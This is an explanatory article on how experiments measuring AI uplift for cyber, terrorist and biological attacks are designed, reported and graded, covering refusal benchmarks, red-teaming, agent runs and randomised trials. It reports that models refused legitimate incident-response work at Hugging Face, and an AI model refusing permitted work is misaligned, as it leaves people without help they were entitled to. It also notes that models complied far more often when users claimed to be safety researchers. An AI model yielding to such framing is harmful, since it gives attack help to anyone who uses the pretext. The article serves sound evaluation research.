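# Experiments that measure AI-assisted attack capability: how they are reported, and their ethics

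## What these experiments measure

Experiments on AI-assisted attack capability test how much AI helps people with harmful acts such as breaking into computer networks, defrauding strangers or taking steps towards a biological weapon. AI companies run these tests before they release a model (the trained system behind a chatbot), and government bodies, universities and non-profits run them too. The results can decide whether a company releases a model. Most large developers have published safety policies that commit them to add safeguards, restrict access or keep a model from the public if its tested capability crosses a set threshold. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes these if-then commitments.

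Attack capability means what a person, a group or an AI system working alone can achieve towards an attack. Uplift is how much access to AI changes what a person can achieve, compared with having the same tools without AI. A fraudster who writes a convincing email with a chatbot gains no uplift if he would have written an equally convincing one without it.

People in the field use the word "uplift" loosely, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several conflicting usages. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, count any gain in human performance from AI access. The UK's AI Security Institute uses the term for bad actors and harmful tasks. OpenAI has applied it to the improvement of one model version over another, which involves no human. Headlines about uplift may therefore refer to quite different measurements.

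### Four questions

Much of the confusion comes from running these together:

1. Will the model answer a harmful request?
2. Does the model have the knowledge to answer it correctly?
3. Does a person do better with the model than without it?
4. Does an attack in the world become more likely?

It is easy to change how often a model refuses requests without changing its knowledge. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that one of Meta's models scored 97 out of 100 on a test of refusals, while a copy with its safeguards removed and no added training in chemistry scored about 3.

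Users may not get all the relevant knowledge a model has. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices several leading models and hours to work with them. The models often scored higher working alone than the novices did using them.

The hardest thing to measure is whether making a person more capable makes an attack more likely, because an attacker also needs materials, money, resolve and enough luck to avoid arrest. Experts who spoke to the broadcaster DW pointed out that a would-be terrorist can already find bomb-making information online without AI. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) counts more than 30 public cases in which AI was used as an operational assistant in terrorism, extremism or mass violence. These cases are evidence that AI is being used, but they don't establish how many would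 have gone the same way without it, and no experiment can settle that directly.

### Question benchmarks and the Tech Against Terrorism test

The question benchmark is the cheapest of the four common designs. Researchers give a model a fixed set of questions and score its answers. A capability benchmark measures whether the answers are correct, and researchers often compare the model's score with an expert baseline, which is the score of qualified specialists on the same tasks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the leading model beat 94% of expert virologists on questions from their own specialities. A refusal benchmark measures whether the model declines to answer.

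Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that counters terrorist activity online, ran a refusal benchmark that the press covered in October 2026. According to LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'*, the group tested 162 models and ranked 134 of them, using 627 questions that a person planning an attack would need answered. A model failed if it gave one complete, specific answer on a mass-casualty subject, or if it scored below 90 out of 100 on a scale that weights refusals by the severity of the subject.

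CBS News reported that three in five models failed, while The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) opened with the finding that all but two gave useful information. These figures are consistent, because 81 models gave a complete answer, another 51 gave useful advice, and two, both from Anthropic, provisionally passed. But the threshold for failure is low, since one bad answer in 627 puts a model in the same class as one that answers everything. LBC reported that only 41 models gave four or more usable responses.

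Models gave a usable response in just under 2% of cases when the user said they were a terrorist and in 16.9% when the user said they were a safety researcher. The models had the same capabilities in both conditions, so the gap comes entirely from how readily they complied.

CBS News quotes the group as saying that the test records whether a model supplies the requested material, "not whether a person could act on it." The test had no participants and no control arm. The group has sometimes claimed more than this. In its July 2026 release on a pilot with 27 models, it said that around a third of responses gave "usable uplift", although nobody had tried to use them. *Guardrails Under Test*, a commentary on the pilot, explains that "uplift" here means what the model supplies beyond what a person could assemble from public sources. The testers ran equivalent web searches automatically and graded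 the difference between the results and the models' responses. Fifteen of the 27 models produced at least one output on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive subjects that went beyond the public material. This is a better control than most refusal tests have, but it only compares texts and doesn't show whether a reader of either could carry anything out.

Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, called the benchmark "one signal amongst many" and objected that refusals can also cause harm. When his company investigated a break-in on its servers, advanced closed models (those available only through the developer's own service) refused to help because they mistook the work for an attack. A benchmark containing only harmful requests cannot measure whether models wrongly refuse legitimate ones.

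### Red-teaming, agents and human trials

In expert red-teaming, specialists probe a model freely for dangerous output. They can follow up on partial answers and find weaknesses that a fixed list would miss. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, object that testers usually stop once harmful content appears, without checking whether anyone could use it, and rarely compare it with the results of an ordinary web search. Specialists who elicit dangerous content prove that the model can produce it, but a failed attempt proves much less, because other specialists with more time might have succeeded. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor quoted by Zhang, says that current tests in general can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

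In an agent-only run, an AI system attempts the whole task with little or no human help. The British and American government AI institutes tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 this way on a 32-step attack path. According to *Guardrails Under Test*, the model reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American systems. Such a run shows how much of an attack a user could delegate, but it does not measure what a skilled person would add. Performance on a test path is also an uncertain guide to performance on a real network with people defending it.

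Of the four designs, only a human trial with a control arm measures uplift itself. One group, the AI arm, has access to AI, while the control arm works without it, usually with ordinary internet search. Vaccaro and colleagues want a third condition in which the AI attempts the task alone, because a good result in the AI arm may otherwise be the model's own answer, passed along by a human. Human trials are expensive and slow. They are also limited in realism, because the participants are volunteers working on a proxy task, a harmless task that needs skills similar to those of the dangerous one. *BioTIER* (2026), a refusal benchmark for biology, treats refusal tests and human trials as complementary, which seems right because they measure different things.

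All four designs depend on elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, attempts and computing budget. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. In a human trial, the participants do part of this work, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, records practitioners' complaints that people in the AI arm often use the AI too little and sometimes rely on it too much. Most of the practitioners thought that participants in safety tests should have some AI training or experience. Such participants are better suited to a test of what a model could do for a determined user than to a forecast about typical users.

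### One participant's path through a trial

Ruth, an invented participant, is a second-year history student who answers a notice for a laboratory study. The details of her trial follow two real ones, the study by Zhang and colleagues and a 153-person laboratory trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

Ruth scores near the bottom of a questionnaire on biology experience, and the researchers accept her because they are studying novices. Like every participant, she takes safety training and a four-hour course on using AI before anyone knows who will get AI. A computer then randomly assigns her to the control arm.

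She receives a laptop with normal web access. The researchers have blocked chatbots on the laptop and the network, switched off AI summaries in search results, and blocked email and messaging so that she cannot ask friends for help. She may read discussion forums but not post. Participants in the AI arm have the same resources plus several leading models.

The participant's task sheet states a goal but no method, so she has to work out which procedure to follow and which materials to request from a list that includes irrelevant ones. She works alone in four-hour sessions over several weeks, and when she fails, she can try again as often as she likes. She keeps notes and periodically records her best guess so far and her confidence in it.

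An assessor who does not know which arm Ruth was in then scores her work against a criterion the researchers set beforehand. Her result counts toward the primary outcome, the one measure they chose in advance to answer their question. If Ruth had quit in week three, the analysts would still have counted her as someone who did not finish, because excluding people who quit could distort the result if AI affects who gives up. On the last day, a survey asks whether she secretly used AI. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 4 of the 76 people in the control arm admitted to occasional use, and excluding them did not change any conclusions.

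The experiment is still imperfect in one way, because Ruth knows that she has no AI. Zhang and colleagues note that there is no placebo for a chatbot, so this can't be hidden from her, and knowing it may make her try less hard or harder.

### Reading the numbers

In a randomised trial, chance alone decides who gets AI. If participants chose for themselves, the most motivated might all pick the AI group and do better for reasons unrelated to AI. Random assignment tends to balance motivation, ability and all other traits across the groups, including traits nobody thought to measure. In a well-run trial, any remaining difference between the groups comes from the AI or from chance, and statistical tests help judge whether chance could plausibly explain it.

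Vaccaro and colleagues express uplift as a ratio:

U = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI

A U value of 1 means no change, and 5 means a fivefold gain. If nobody in the control arm succeeds, U is infinite, which is treated as a reason for the closest scrutiny. But in a small trial, a single lucky success in the AI-assisted arm could produce that result, so the raw counts should be reported with the ratio.

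In the laboratory trial, 4 of 77 people in the AI arm (5.2%) completed the primary outcome, against 5 of 76 in the control arm (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. A confidence interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated a trial many times, about 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true value. This interval is wide enough to include effects ranging from AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter to AI multiplying it by about 2.6.

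The P value is the probability of getting a result at least as favourable to AI as the one observed if AI made no difference. By convention, researchers call a result significant when P is below 0.05. In the laboratory trial P was 0.759, so the result was not significant. Zhang and colleagues gave novices questions on a screen instead of laboratory work, and found those with AI 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87 that lies wholly above 1. Both trials used models from 2025. The kind of task evidently matters a great deal, but so few people finished the laboratory work that AI may still have had a real effect there.

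Statistical power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. With so few successes in either arm, the laboratory trial had, by a rough calculation, less than an even chance of detecting a true doubling of the success rate. A result of "no significant difference" from a trial with low power is therefore weak evidence of safety.

Specialists disagree about where to set the threshold for statistical significance. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, so they keep the 0.05 threshold and ask for 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would matter for safety. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets 0.005 for new causal claims, which cuts false alarms but, with the same number of participants, misses more real effects. *Measuring skill-based uplift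 from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects the whole approach. Following a trial run with volunteers, it concludes that uplift studies should aim for a rich description of how AI changes people's work, since regulators and designers do not currently need a single go/no-go answer. Such a description is worth having, but a company whose policy ties safeguards to a capability threshold has to decide whether its model has crossed it, and for that it needs an estimate with a known margin of error.

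### What a reader needs to see

To check any of these results, an outsider needs the exact tasks, the model versions and settings, the prompts, the scoring rules and a good sample of the answers that counted as successes. Mistakes are common enough to justify this checking. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites a finding that about a quarter of articles contain non-trivial coding errors, even in fields that require authors to share data and code.

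In research on attack capability, the material outsiders need to check the scoring can also be an information hazard, a risk of harm from the spread of true information. A scoring guide shows which steps matter and where beginners go wrong. The best transcripts from an AI arm may amount to working instructions, and an attacker could use a full table of which models answered which requests to pick a model. Once this material is public, the research team cannot control who reads it. Vaccaro and colleagues see the danger even in pre-registration, the dated public record of what researchers will measure and how, and propose that government institutes hold such records under controlled access.

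## What makes a comparison matched

A comparison is matched if the groups differ in AI access and in nothing else that could change the result. The difference between their results measures uplift only if the comparison is matched. No trial is perfectly matched, because two groups of people always differ in other ways. Researchers can fix the conditions they control, such as the time limit, and rely on random assignment for the rest.

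### What has to be equal

Skill often varies widely between people, and random assignment alone may not balance it in a small trial. If twenty volunteers include three who have worked in a laboratory, and a computer splits them at random into two groups of ten, all three land in the same group about one time in five. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore recommends that researchers measure expertise and familiarity with AI before assignment and, in trials of fewer than 500 people, randomise separately within bands of similar participants.

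Both groups need the same task, in the same words and with the same supporting documents. Finding the right scientific paper and then applying it is a different task from applying a paper that has been provided, and AI may help much more with one than with the other.

Both arms need the same time limit, but participants may spend different amounts of time within it. *Principles and Guidelines* treats extra effort in the AI arm as a possible distortion and asks for results with and without an adjustment for time. For a safety test, the unadjusted result seems better to lead with, because a chatbot has helped a would-be attacker if it keeps him working when he would otherwise have given up.

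Tools are hard to equalise because AI tends to come with other changes. If the AI arm also gets a training course or a tidier workspace, nobody can tell whether the AI or the other change helped. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends giving the control arm the same screen layout with the AI features switched off. A poor interface can also hide an effect. In the trial run behind *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, volunteers used an AI system with voice and video that had a less polished interface than public chatbots, which made some of their difficulties worse.

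An unequal number of attempts can produce an apparent uplift where there is none. If each attempt at a task has an independent 10% chance of success, a person with one attempt succeeds 10% of the time and a person with three succeeds 27%. That looks like a 2.7-fold uplift, even though no AI was involved. Keeping only the best of several runs by a model has the same effect.

The same rubric has to apply to both groups. Hiding the group from the grader, as in Ruth's trial, is especially important because AI changes how answers look. In the biology study by Zhang and colleagues, access to AI made written responses about 38 words longer on average and increased the use of step-by-step lists. A grader who rewards text that looks thorough would give the AI group credit for style.

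Finally, comparing two results requires expressing them in the same effect measure. The same data give different numbers for a ratio of success rates, a ratio of odds and a difference in percentage points.

### Which AI, and with which safeguards

"AI access" is too vague a description of a treatment. A reader needs to know the model and its exact version, the tools attached to it, any limits on use and whether its safeguards were on.

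For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift trials in fields such as biosecurity, cybersecurity and education. They identified nine methodological problems from the interviews and rated how specific each one is to language models. Only one problem got the highest rating, which is that the AI participants receive may stop matching the one specified in the study design. Developers update models and change safety filters during a study, sometimes without announcing it, whereas a drug's formula stays the same throughout a trial. If a model improves in week three, early and late participants have received different treatments, and the average of their results doesn't measure the effect of either version.

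A trial run with safeguards on measures what an ordinary user would get from the model, while one run with them off comes closer to measuring what someone who had bypassed them could get. A small uplift measured with safeguards on may not stay small once somebody gets past them. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to state which safeguards were active during a test. It cites criticism that reporting results only for models with safeguards applied makes the models look less dangerous than they would be after a successful bypass.

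### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

A February 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues meets only some of these conditions. Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, ran it with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and researchers at Oxford and Berkeley. Fifty-seven novices worked on eight benchmarks, either with several AI models or with the internet only.

Ten participants, with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology, answered the six sets of multiple-choice and short-answer questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. They did the two long benchmarks, typically one task each, and the researchers randomly assigned each person to one condition.

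Alternation controls for differences in skill because the same people appear in both arms, but it also means the results on all six question sets come from ten people. Participants may carry what they learn from AI on one question over to the next question without AI, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. The researchers used self-reported backgrounds to decide who was a novice, and one set of notes from the control condition mentions past laboratory work.

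Participants with AI could choose among models including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and could request one long research report an hour. The researchers added Claude Opus 4 when it came out halfway through the study. This broke the rule that the treatment should stay fixed, but only 11% of participants used the new model, and the researchers found no significant effect on the results.

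Novices with AI did better than those without it on seven of the eight benchmarks. They were also more confident, though both groups were overconfident. When people said they were 100% sure, those with AI were right about 45% of the time and those without it about 35%.

The models' public safeguards were on. An automated reading of participants' notes found signs of difficulty getting sensitive information in 10.4% of cases. The abstract states that the other 89.6% "reported little difficulty", but some of them may have met refusals without writing about them. Still, people with AI scored far above the control arm, so the safeguards can't have blocked much of the help.

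### Novices against experts

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, novices without it 5.1% and experts 22.2%. The experts also came second on a test about handling human pathogens (31.0%, against 41.3% for novices with AI), but they beat novices with AI on one about molecular biology methods (32.5% against 25.3%). Novices with AI beat the expert baseline on three of the four benchmarks that had one. When Scale AI presented the study to the public, it said that AI can in some cases approximate years of biology training in hours.

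The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half. The experts could use any resource except AI and colleagues. The two groups therefore differed in training, AI access and time, and we cannot tell from the scores alone how much each contributed.

Novices without AI hardly improved as a session went on, which supports the comparison between the two groups of novices, though both had the same limits anyway. It does not show how much another hour would help a virologist, because an expert who is stuck usually knows where to look next. Novices with AI did improve with time on the pathogen test, so their lead over the experts on that test would have been smaller after half an hour.

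The researchers could remove most of the difference in time without a new experiment. Participants recorded their best guess every 30 minutes, so their early guesses could be compared with the experts' scores. Until someone does this, the accurate claim is that novices with AI and up to 90 minutes outscored experts who had no AI and at most 30 minutes.

### The long virology task

The exception among the eight benchmarks was a long design exercise in virology. It consisted of two hours of reading followed by six parts, and took up to 13 hours in total. Among the 15 participants, those with only the internet averaged 58.2% and those with AI averaged 53.4%. The difference was not statistically significant.

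Everyone in both arms began with the published paper that describes the central method, so the arms were matched on information and the comparison between them is fair. But it measured only what AI adds once people have the paper, and finding the right source is one of the things AI does well. Zhang and colleagues think AI made no difference because the control arm already had the paper, and they may be right. With so few participants, though, a moderate effect in either direction could easily have gone unnoticed, and only a repeat without the paper could test their explanation.

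The comparison between people and models working alone is much less well matched. The models did not receive the paper and had to search for it, though this may not have lowered their scores much, because they had web access and consistently found suitable literature. But two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts, and the researchers counted every refusal as a zero. Because of an omission in the participants' instructions, people and models were also scored on slightly different criteria. Novices with AI outscored the average model on this task, but the refusals lowered that average, so it is a poor guide to what the models could have done.

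### What "4.16 times" means

The paper's headline claim, that AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate, overstates the finding, because 4.16 is an odds ratio.

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. After statistical adjustment, the paper puts accuracy at about 5% without AI and over 17% with it. The ratio of accuracies, which is what "times as accurate" normally means, is:

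0.17 ÷ 0.05 = 3.4

The odds ratio takes one more step:

- Odds without AI: 0.05 ÷ 0.95 = 0.053
- Odds with AI: 0.17 ÷ 0.83 = 0.205
- Odds ratio: 0.205 ÷ 0.053 = 3.9

Rounding explains the rest of the gap between 3.9 and 4.16. For example, accuracies of 4.8% and 17.3% fit the paper's description and give an odds ratio of 4.15, though the second accuracy is only 3.6 times the first. If accuracy had risen 4.16-fold from 5%, it would have reached about 21%. The paper also labels the interval around the figure, 2.63 to 6.87, as an odds-ratio interval. With a 5% baseline, that means novices with AI were between about 2.4 and 5.3 times as accurate as those without it. The corrected figures still support the conclusion that AI helped these novices a great deal.

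Odds ratios are a legitimate measure, and common statistical models produce them directly. An odds ratio is close to the plain ratio of success rates when success is rare, but differs more from it as success becomes common. The scores in this table come from Zhang and colleagues, and the last two columns are calculated from those scores.

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Ratio of scores | Odds ratio |
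|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | 5.1% | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 10.4% | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| One coding task from ABC-Bench | 77.8% | 16.7% | 4.7 | 17.5 |

A headline could report the same coding result as nearly five times or more than seventeen times, depending on the measure, and the paper uses both measures. The paper's description of the pathogen score with AI as nearly four times the control score is a plain ratio, so it can't be compared directly with the 4.16. Comparisons between studies also need to use the same measure. The 0.79 in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is a ratio of success rates, so the figure to compare it with here is about 3.4.

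Plain ratios have their own weakness. When the control arm scores near zero, a small change in its score changes the ratio a lot. Two participants answered each of the 60 virology questions, for 120 answers in total. If half came from each condition, the control arm's 5.1% is about three correct answers, and a fourth would have lowered the ratio from about 5.5 to about 4. For scores this low, the difference in percentage points (22.6 on this test) is more stable and should be reported with any ratio.

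### A contest without random assignment

In November 2025 Hack The Box, a company that runs a training platform for security professionals, held a 72-hour hacking contest called NeuroGrid, with 36 challenges in nine areas of security. Some teams used AI agents under human supervision, and others had only human members. The analysis covers the 120 AI teams and 958 human-only teams that attempted at least one challenge.

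Hack The Box's report on the contest, *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, calls it the "largest controlled comparison" of its kind, and Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* repeats much of that wording. All teams faced the same challenges within the same 72 hours. But the report describes no random assignment, and the teams appear to have chosen whether to enter with AI. It also mentions no check that the human-only teams avoided chatbots.

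Self-selection alone can produce a large difference. Suppose AI had no effect and every team was either serious, solving 30% of the challenges, or casual, solving 5%. If 80% of the AI teams were serious but only 30% of the human-only teams were, the AI teams would average 25%, twice the human-only teams' 12.5%.

Something like this probably happened, since connecting an AI agent to a hacking platform takes skill and preparation, while a human-only team can enter on a whim. Only 441 of the 958 human-only teams that tried a challenge solved at least one, compared with 87 of 120 AI teams. The AI teams' advantage also shrank from 3.2 times across all teams to 1.69 times among the top 5% of each group, which would happen if casual entrants lowered the human average. It would also happen if AI helped weaker teams more, and the top 5% of the AI teams is only six teams. Among the very best teams,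 the bias could favor the human-only group, because the best hackers may have preferred to compete without AI. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32.

The choice of effect measure adds to the uncertainty, because the same contest yields a ratio of 1.7, 2.7 or 3.2 depending on which teams count and how the analyst averages. Hack The Box gets 3.2 by dividing the AI teams' solve rate by the human-only teams' rate for each challenge, then averaging the ratios. This gives every challenge equal weight, however few teams solve it. For example, a challenge solved by 5% of AI teams and 1% of human-only teams has a ratio of 5, and one solved by 60% and 50% has a ratio of 1.2. The average would be 3.1, even though the AI teams solved only about 1.3 times as much overall. The report also gives solve rates of 27% and 16%, a ratio of 1.7, but according to its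 cover these apply to teams that completed at least one challenge. Across all active teams, the rates are roughly 20% and 7%, a ratio of 2.7.

Reports can disagree even on the direction of a result. Hack The Box reports that among all teams that solved a challenge, AI teams were 43% faster by median time. Help Net Security reports that they were marginally slower on average. Both can be true if a minority of AI teams took very long and raised the mean.

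The contest is still useful for describing how teams that chose AI performed under pressure. A security manager cannot use it to estimate how much better her existing team would do with AI, although the report presents it for that purpose.

### When the control arm gets AI too

A control arm can lose its purpose if its participants are exposed to AI, which researchers call contamination. This can happen even when everyone follows the rules, because search engines now place AI-written summaries above their results. A participant told to use "only the internet" may therefore read a model's answer before reaching the first web page.

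Contamination usually makes uplift look smaller than it is. Suppose people succeed 5% of the time without AI and 17% with it, but a quarter of the control arm gets the full benefit of AI anyway. The control arm's success rate rises to 8%, and the measured ratio of the two arms' success rates falls from 3.4 to 2.1. In a safety test, this is the more dangerous kind of error because it makes the model look less harmful than it is.

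Zhang and colleagues told people in the control group to use the search engine's "Web" tab, which leaves out AI summaries. Their platform logged every call to a model, but they acknowledge that people could have used AI elsewhere. They argue that participants had little reason to cheat, since most of those on the written tasks worked in person for an hourly wage with no bonus for good scores. Their argument is reasonable but hard to verify. *Principles and Guidelines* favors objective records such as browser logs and screen recordings. It also recommends that researchers keep everyone in their assigned group for the main analysis and separately estimate AI's effect on the people who followed the rules.

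Contamination can also come from the test itself. A few participants found questions from two of the benchmarks posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting data early on one benchmark and asked participants not to look at the answers to the other. Both arms could search the web, so neither had a clear advantage from the leak, but it could have raised scores in both and narrowed the gap between them.

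Paskov and colleagues say that earlier fields also faced contamination, but that the usual remedies no longer work well enough. This is partly because fewer and fewer people work without AI. A trial that blocks all AI in the control arm measures the effect of having AI at all, compared with an internet without AI, which is becoming rare. A developer deciding whether to release a new model may need a different comparison, in which the control arm has the search engines and older models that anyone can already use. The new model could show a large uplift in the first trial and almost none in the second. Either design is acceptable, but a report has to state which one it used.

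### Real attackers are never matched

A sceptic can object that matching is pointless because it gives a precise measurement of a situation that never occurs. Real attackers aren't sorted into balanced groups. They pick their own targets and tools, work for as long as they like, and combine AI with whatever skills and contacts they already have. Some will be much better with AI than any paid volunteer.

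The objection is about forecasting, but a matched trial shows whether AI access caused the difference between two groups, not how often attackers will succeed next year. *Principles and Guidelines* distinguishes between the two, since a sound causal result does not by itself apply to other people, tasks or versions of a model. The forecast still needs the causal result, because counts of AI-assisted attacks, such as Tech Against Terrorism's, can't show what difference AI access made.

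This answers most of the objection, but a perfectly matched trial with the wrong people or the wrong task still gives a reliable but useless answer. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues that uplift is a clear idea only once researchers have described the actor, including the actor's motives and resources. That need not conflict with matching, which concerns only the differences between the arms. Researchers can make both arms as realistic as their resources allow, with long sessions, capable participants and a free choice of methods, and still vary only the AI.

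*Principles and Guidelines* offers a template for reporting such a result without overstating it: name the people, the task, the AI, the alternative and the size of the effect. For the virology questions, the statement would be roughly that, among ten people with little or no laboratory experience, access to several leading mid-2025 models with public safeguards on raised the share of correct answers from 5.1% to 27.7%, compared with web search without AI summaries. Participants had up to 90 minutes per question in both conditions.

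## Why the experiments take expert time

A matched comparison takes mostly people's time, and much of that has to come from specialists. People have to write the questions for a benchmark, check the answers and measure how qualified people perform on them, although running the finished benchmark on a new model takes little more than computing power. A human trial also requires recruiting participants, supervising them and grading a large amount of work.

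### The work that needs specialists

| Job | What other staff or software can do | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a realistic task | Junior staff can run volunteers through drafts | They may not notice that the harmless task leaves out the hardest skill in the dangerous one |
| Writing and checking answers | A model can draft questions and mark schemes | Plausible errors get through, and a wrong mark scheme penalises correct answers |
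| Setting a baseline | Researchers can reuse an older expert baseline | The earlier experts may have had different tools or time limits |
| Eliciting the model's best performance | Scripts can vary prompts and repeat runs | A script may record a trivial obstacle as a lack of capability |
| Judging open-ended work | Instruments can measure physical products, and a model can give first scores | An AI grader has biases that only a comparison with human graders reveals |
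| Supervising safety | Facilitators can handle attendance and equipment | They may not recognise a hazard in time |
| Reviewing the report for sensitive detail | Software can flag known terms | Details that look harmless alone can matter in combination |

The task is probably the hardest thing to get right. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, lists five requirements in order of importance. The task must be safe even when a beginner gets it wrong. Hardly anyone in the control arm should be able to finish it, because the experiment can't detect uplift if most people succeed without AI. It should resemble what the imagined attacker would have to do, using the equipment they would have. It should have stages that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one, and the outcome should depend as little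 as possible on an observer's opinion.

Specialists are not very good at predicting how hard a task will be for beginners. Hong and colleagues planned their laboratory trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm would complete the main sequence. Subject specialists and experienced forecasters, surveyed separately, predicted 12.0% for the control arm and 27.0% for the AI arm. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Hong and colleagues also overestimated the difficulty of one component task, growing cells, which 55% of the control arm completed. Only test runs with real beginners would have revealed these errors, and Hong and colleagues suggest larger ones in future.

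A harmless proxy task must also predict performance on the dangerous task it stands in for. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that experts rate each task on 18 features, such as complexity, the knowledge it requires and how easily others could detect it, and then compute how similar the two tasks are. In their worked example, a similarity of 0.78 gives an 88% probability that the proxy is valid. They made up the numbers for illustration, and the same formula gives a 68% probability even when the tasks have no similarity. To get real numbers, researchers would have to measure uplift on target tasks as well as proxies, which they can't do when the target is dangerous. They can test the method on pairs of harmless tasks, but an expert still has to judge whether the result carries over to dangerous ones.

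Elicitation takes skill as well as money. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models on two purpose-built practice networks. Performance rose with the logarithm of the computing budget, so each doubling added roughly the same amount, and the researchers saw no plateau. A score from an agent-only run therefore depends partly on how much the testers spent.

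Elicitation also varies widely between participants in a human trial. Some people in the AI arm of the laboratory trial hardly used the models, and 40% never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. Heavier users did no better at growing cells, which suggests that telling people to use AI more would not have helped. But people who are struggling may ask more questions, which could hide a benefit from heavier use.

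### What grading costs

The best-documented grading effort is in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study that Amazon ran with specialists from Nemesys Insights. In it, 527 people with little relevant training wrote plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but nobody carried out any part of a plan. Some participants had a pre-release model, and others had only a search engine.

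The organisers invited more than 7,000 people, and over 2,000 registered. Staff vetted all of them by hand. Every participant attended a six-hour session, and about a third returned for a four-hour one. Each session had one facilitator for every five to 15 people. This came to roughly 3,900 participant-hours and between 260 and 780 facilitator-hours. Facilitators also checked that each plan was complete and removed remarks that would have shown the graders that its writer had used AI.

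The participants produced about 700 plans. Two technical experts and two experts on terrorist or criminal operations scored each plan, and one or two more joined when the scores were too far apart. That makes about 2,800 gradings, not counting the extra ones. If each took an hour, a figure assumed here for illustration, grading alone would take about 2,800 expert-hours. The paper lists 46 technical and 32 operational experts but gives a total of 67. The same 11 people probably graded both the radiological and the nuclear plans, since counting them once gives exactly 67.

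Even with this much effort, the experts' scores depended on their field. For one type of weapon, technical experts gave plans an average 7% chance of leading to delivery of the weapon, while operational experts gave them 25%. Gupta and colleagues used the lower figure to decide whether a plan was reliable enough to cause concern. Someone most worried about missing a danger might have used the higher one.

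The researchers also tried an automated measure, a program that looked for words typical of instructions and of science. For every type of weapon, it classified at least 96% of the AI-assisted cases as technical instruction. Human experts judged the quality of the instruction, which the program did not measure, and rated between 19% and 69% of the cases as expert-level, depending on the weapon.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that AI systems could give initial scores for human experts to check, if someone first compares the results with fully human grading. A developer that follows *STREAM (ChemBio)* must report whether anyone made this comparison. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of models on business decisions, compares human graders with an AI judge but does not settle whether weaker models overrate stronger ones. Such overrating would matter in a safety test, where the grader may well be an older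 model than the one being tested.

Human grading is hard to repeat because the original experts eventually move on to other work and, as *EuroExec* acknowledges, a new group of graders would give different scores. A company that wants to compare this year's model with last year's may have to ask the new graders to score both.

### Supervision and review

The Los Alamos researchers think beginners in a laboratory need constant observation, ideally by several people who take notes independently. The observers also need clear rules about when to step in, because advising a participant can change the result.

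Hong and colleagues kept a laboratory running for eight weeks, with morning and afternoon groups. An independent statistician handled the random assignment. Two coordinators collected samples so that the rest of the staff would not know who had made them, and a three-person committee decided who had attended enough sessions to count as completing the study. An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publication and authorised it. Two of the study's funders each had a representative on that board.

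The right reviewer can be hard to find. In a test by the US Government Accountability Office, a bomb-squad commander did the check. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developers may leave sensitive details out of a public report if they give those details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. This protects the details, but it requires a second group of experts to read the evidence.

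### How many participants a trial needs

An invented example shows how quickly the hours add up. Suppose that 10% of people succeed at a task without AI, and researchers want to know whether AI raises this to 20%. They choose 80% power and the usual two-sided 5% significance level. A standard approximation for the number of people in each arm is:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

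Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI, and 7.85 follows from the chosen power and significance level. The example gives 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16) ÷ 0.01, or about 200 people per arm. At eight hours each, the 400 participants would spend 3,200 hours on the task.

The number rises steeply when success is rare, even if AI still doubles the success rate:

| Success rate without and with AI | People per arm | Expected successes in each arm | Participant-hours |
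|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 | 20 and 40 | 3,200 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 | 22 and 43 | 6,900 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 | 23 and 46 | 37,000 |

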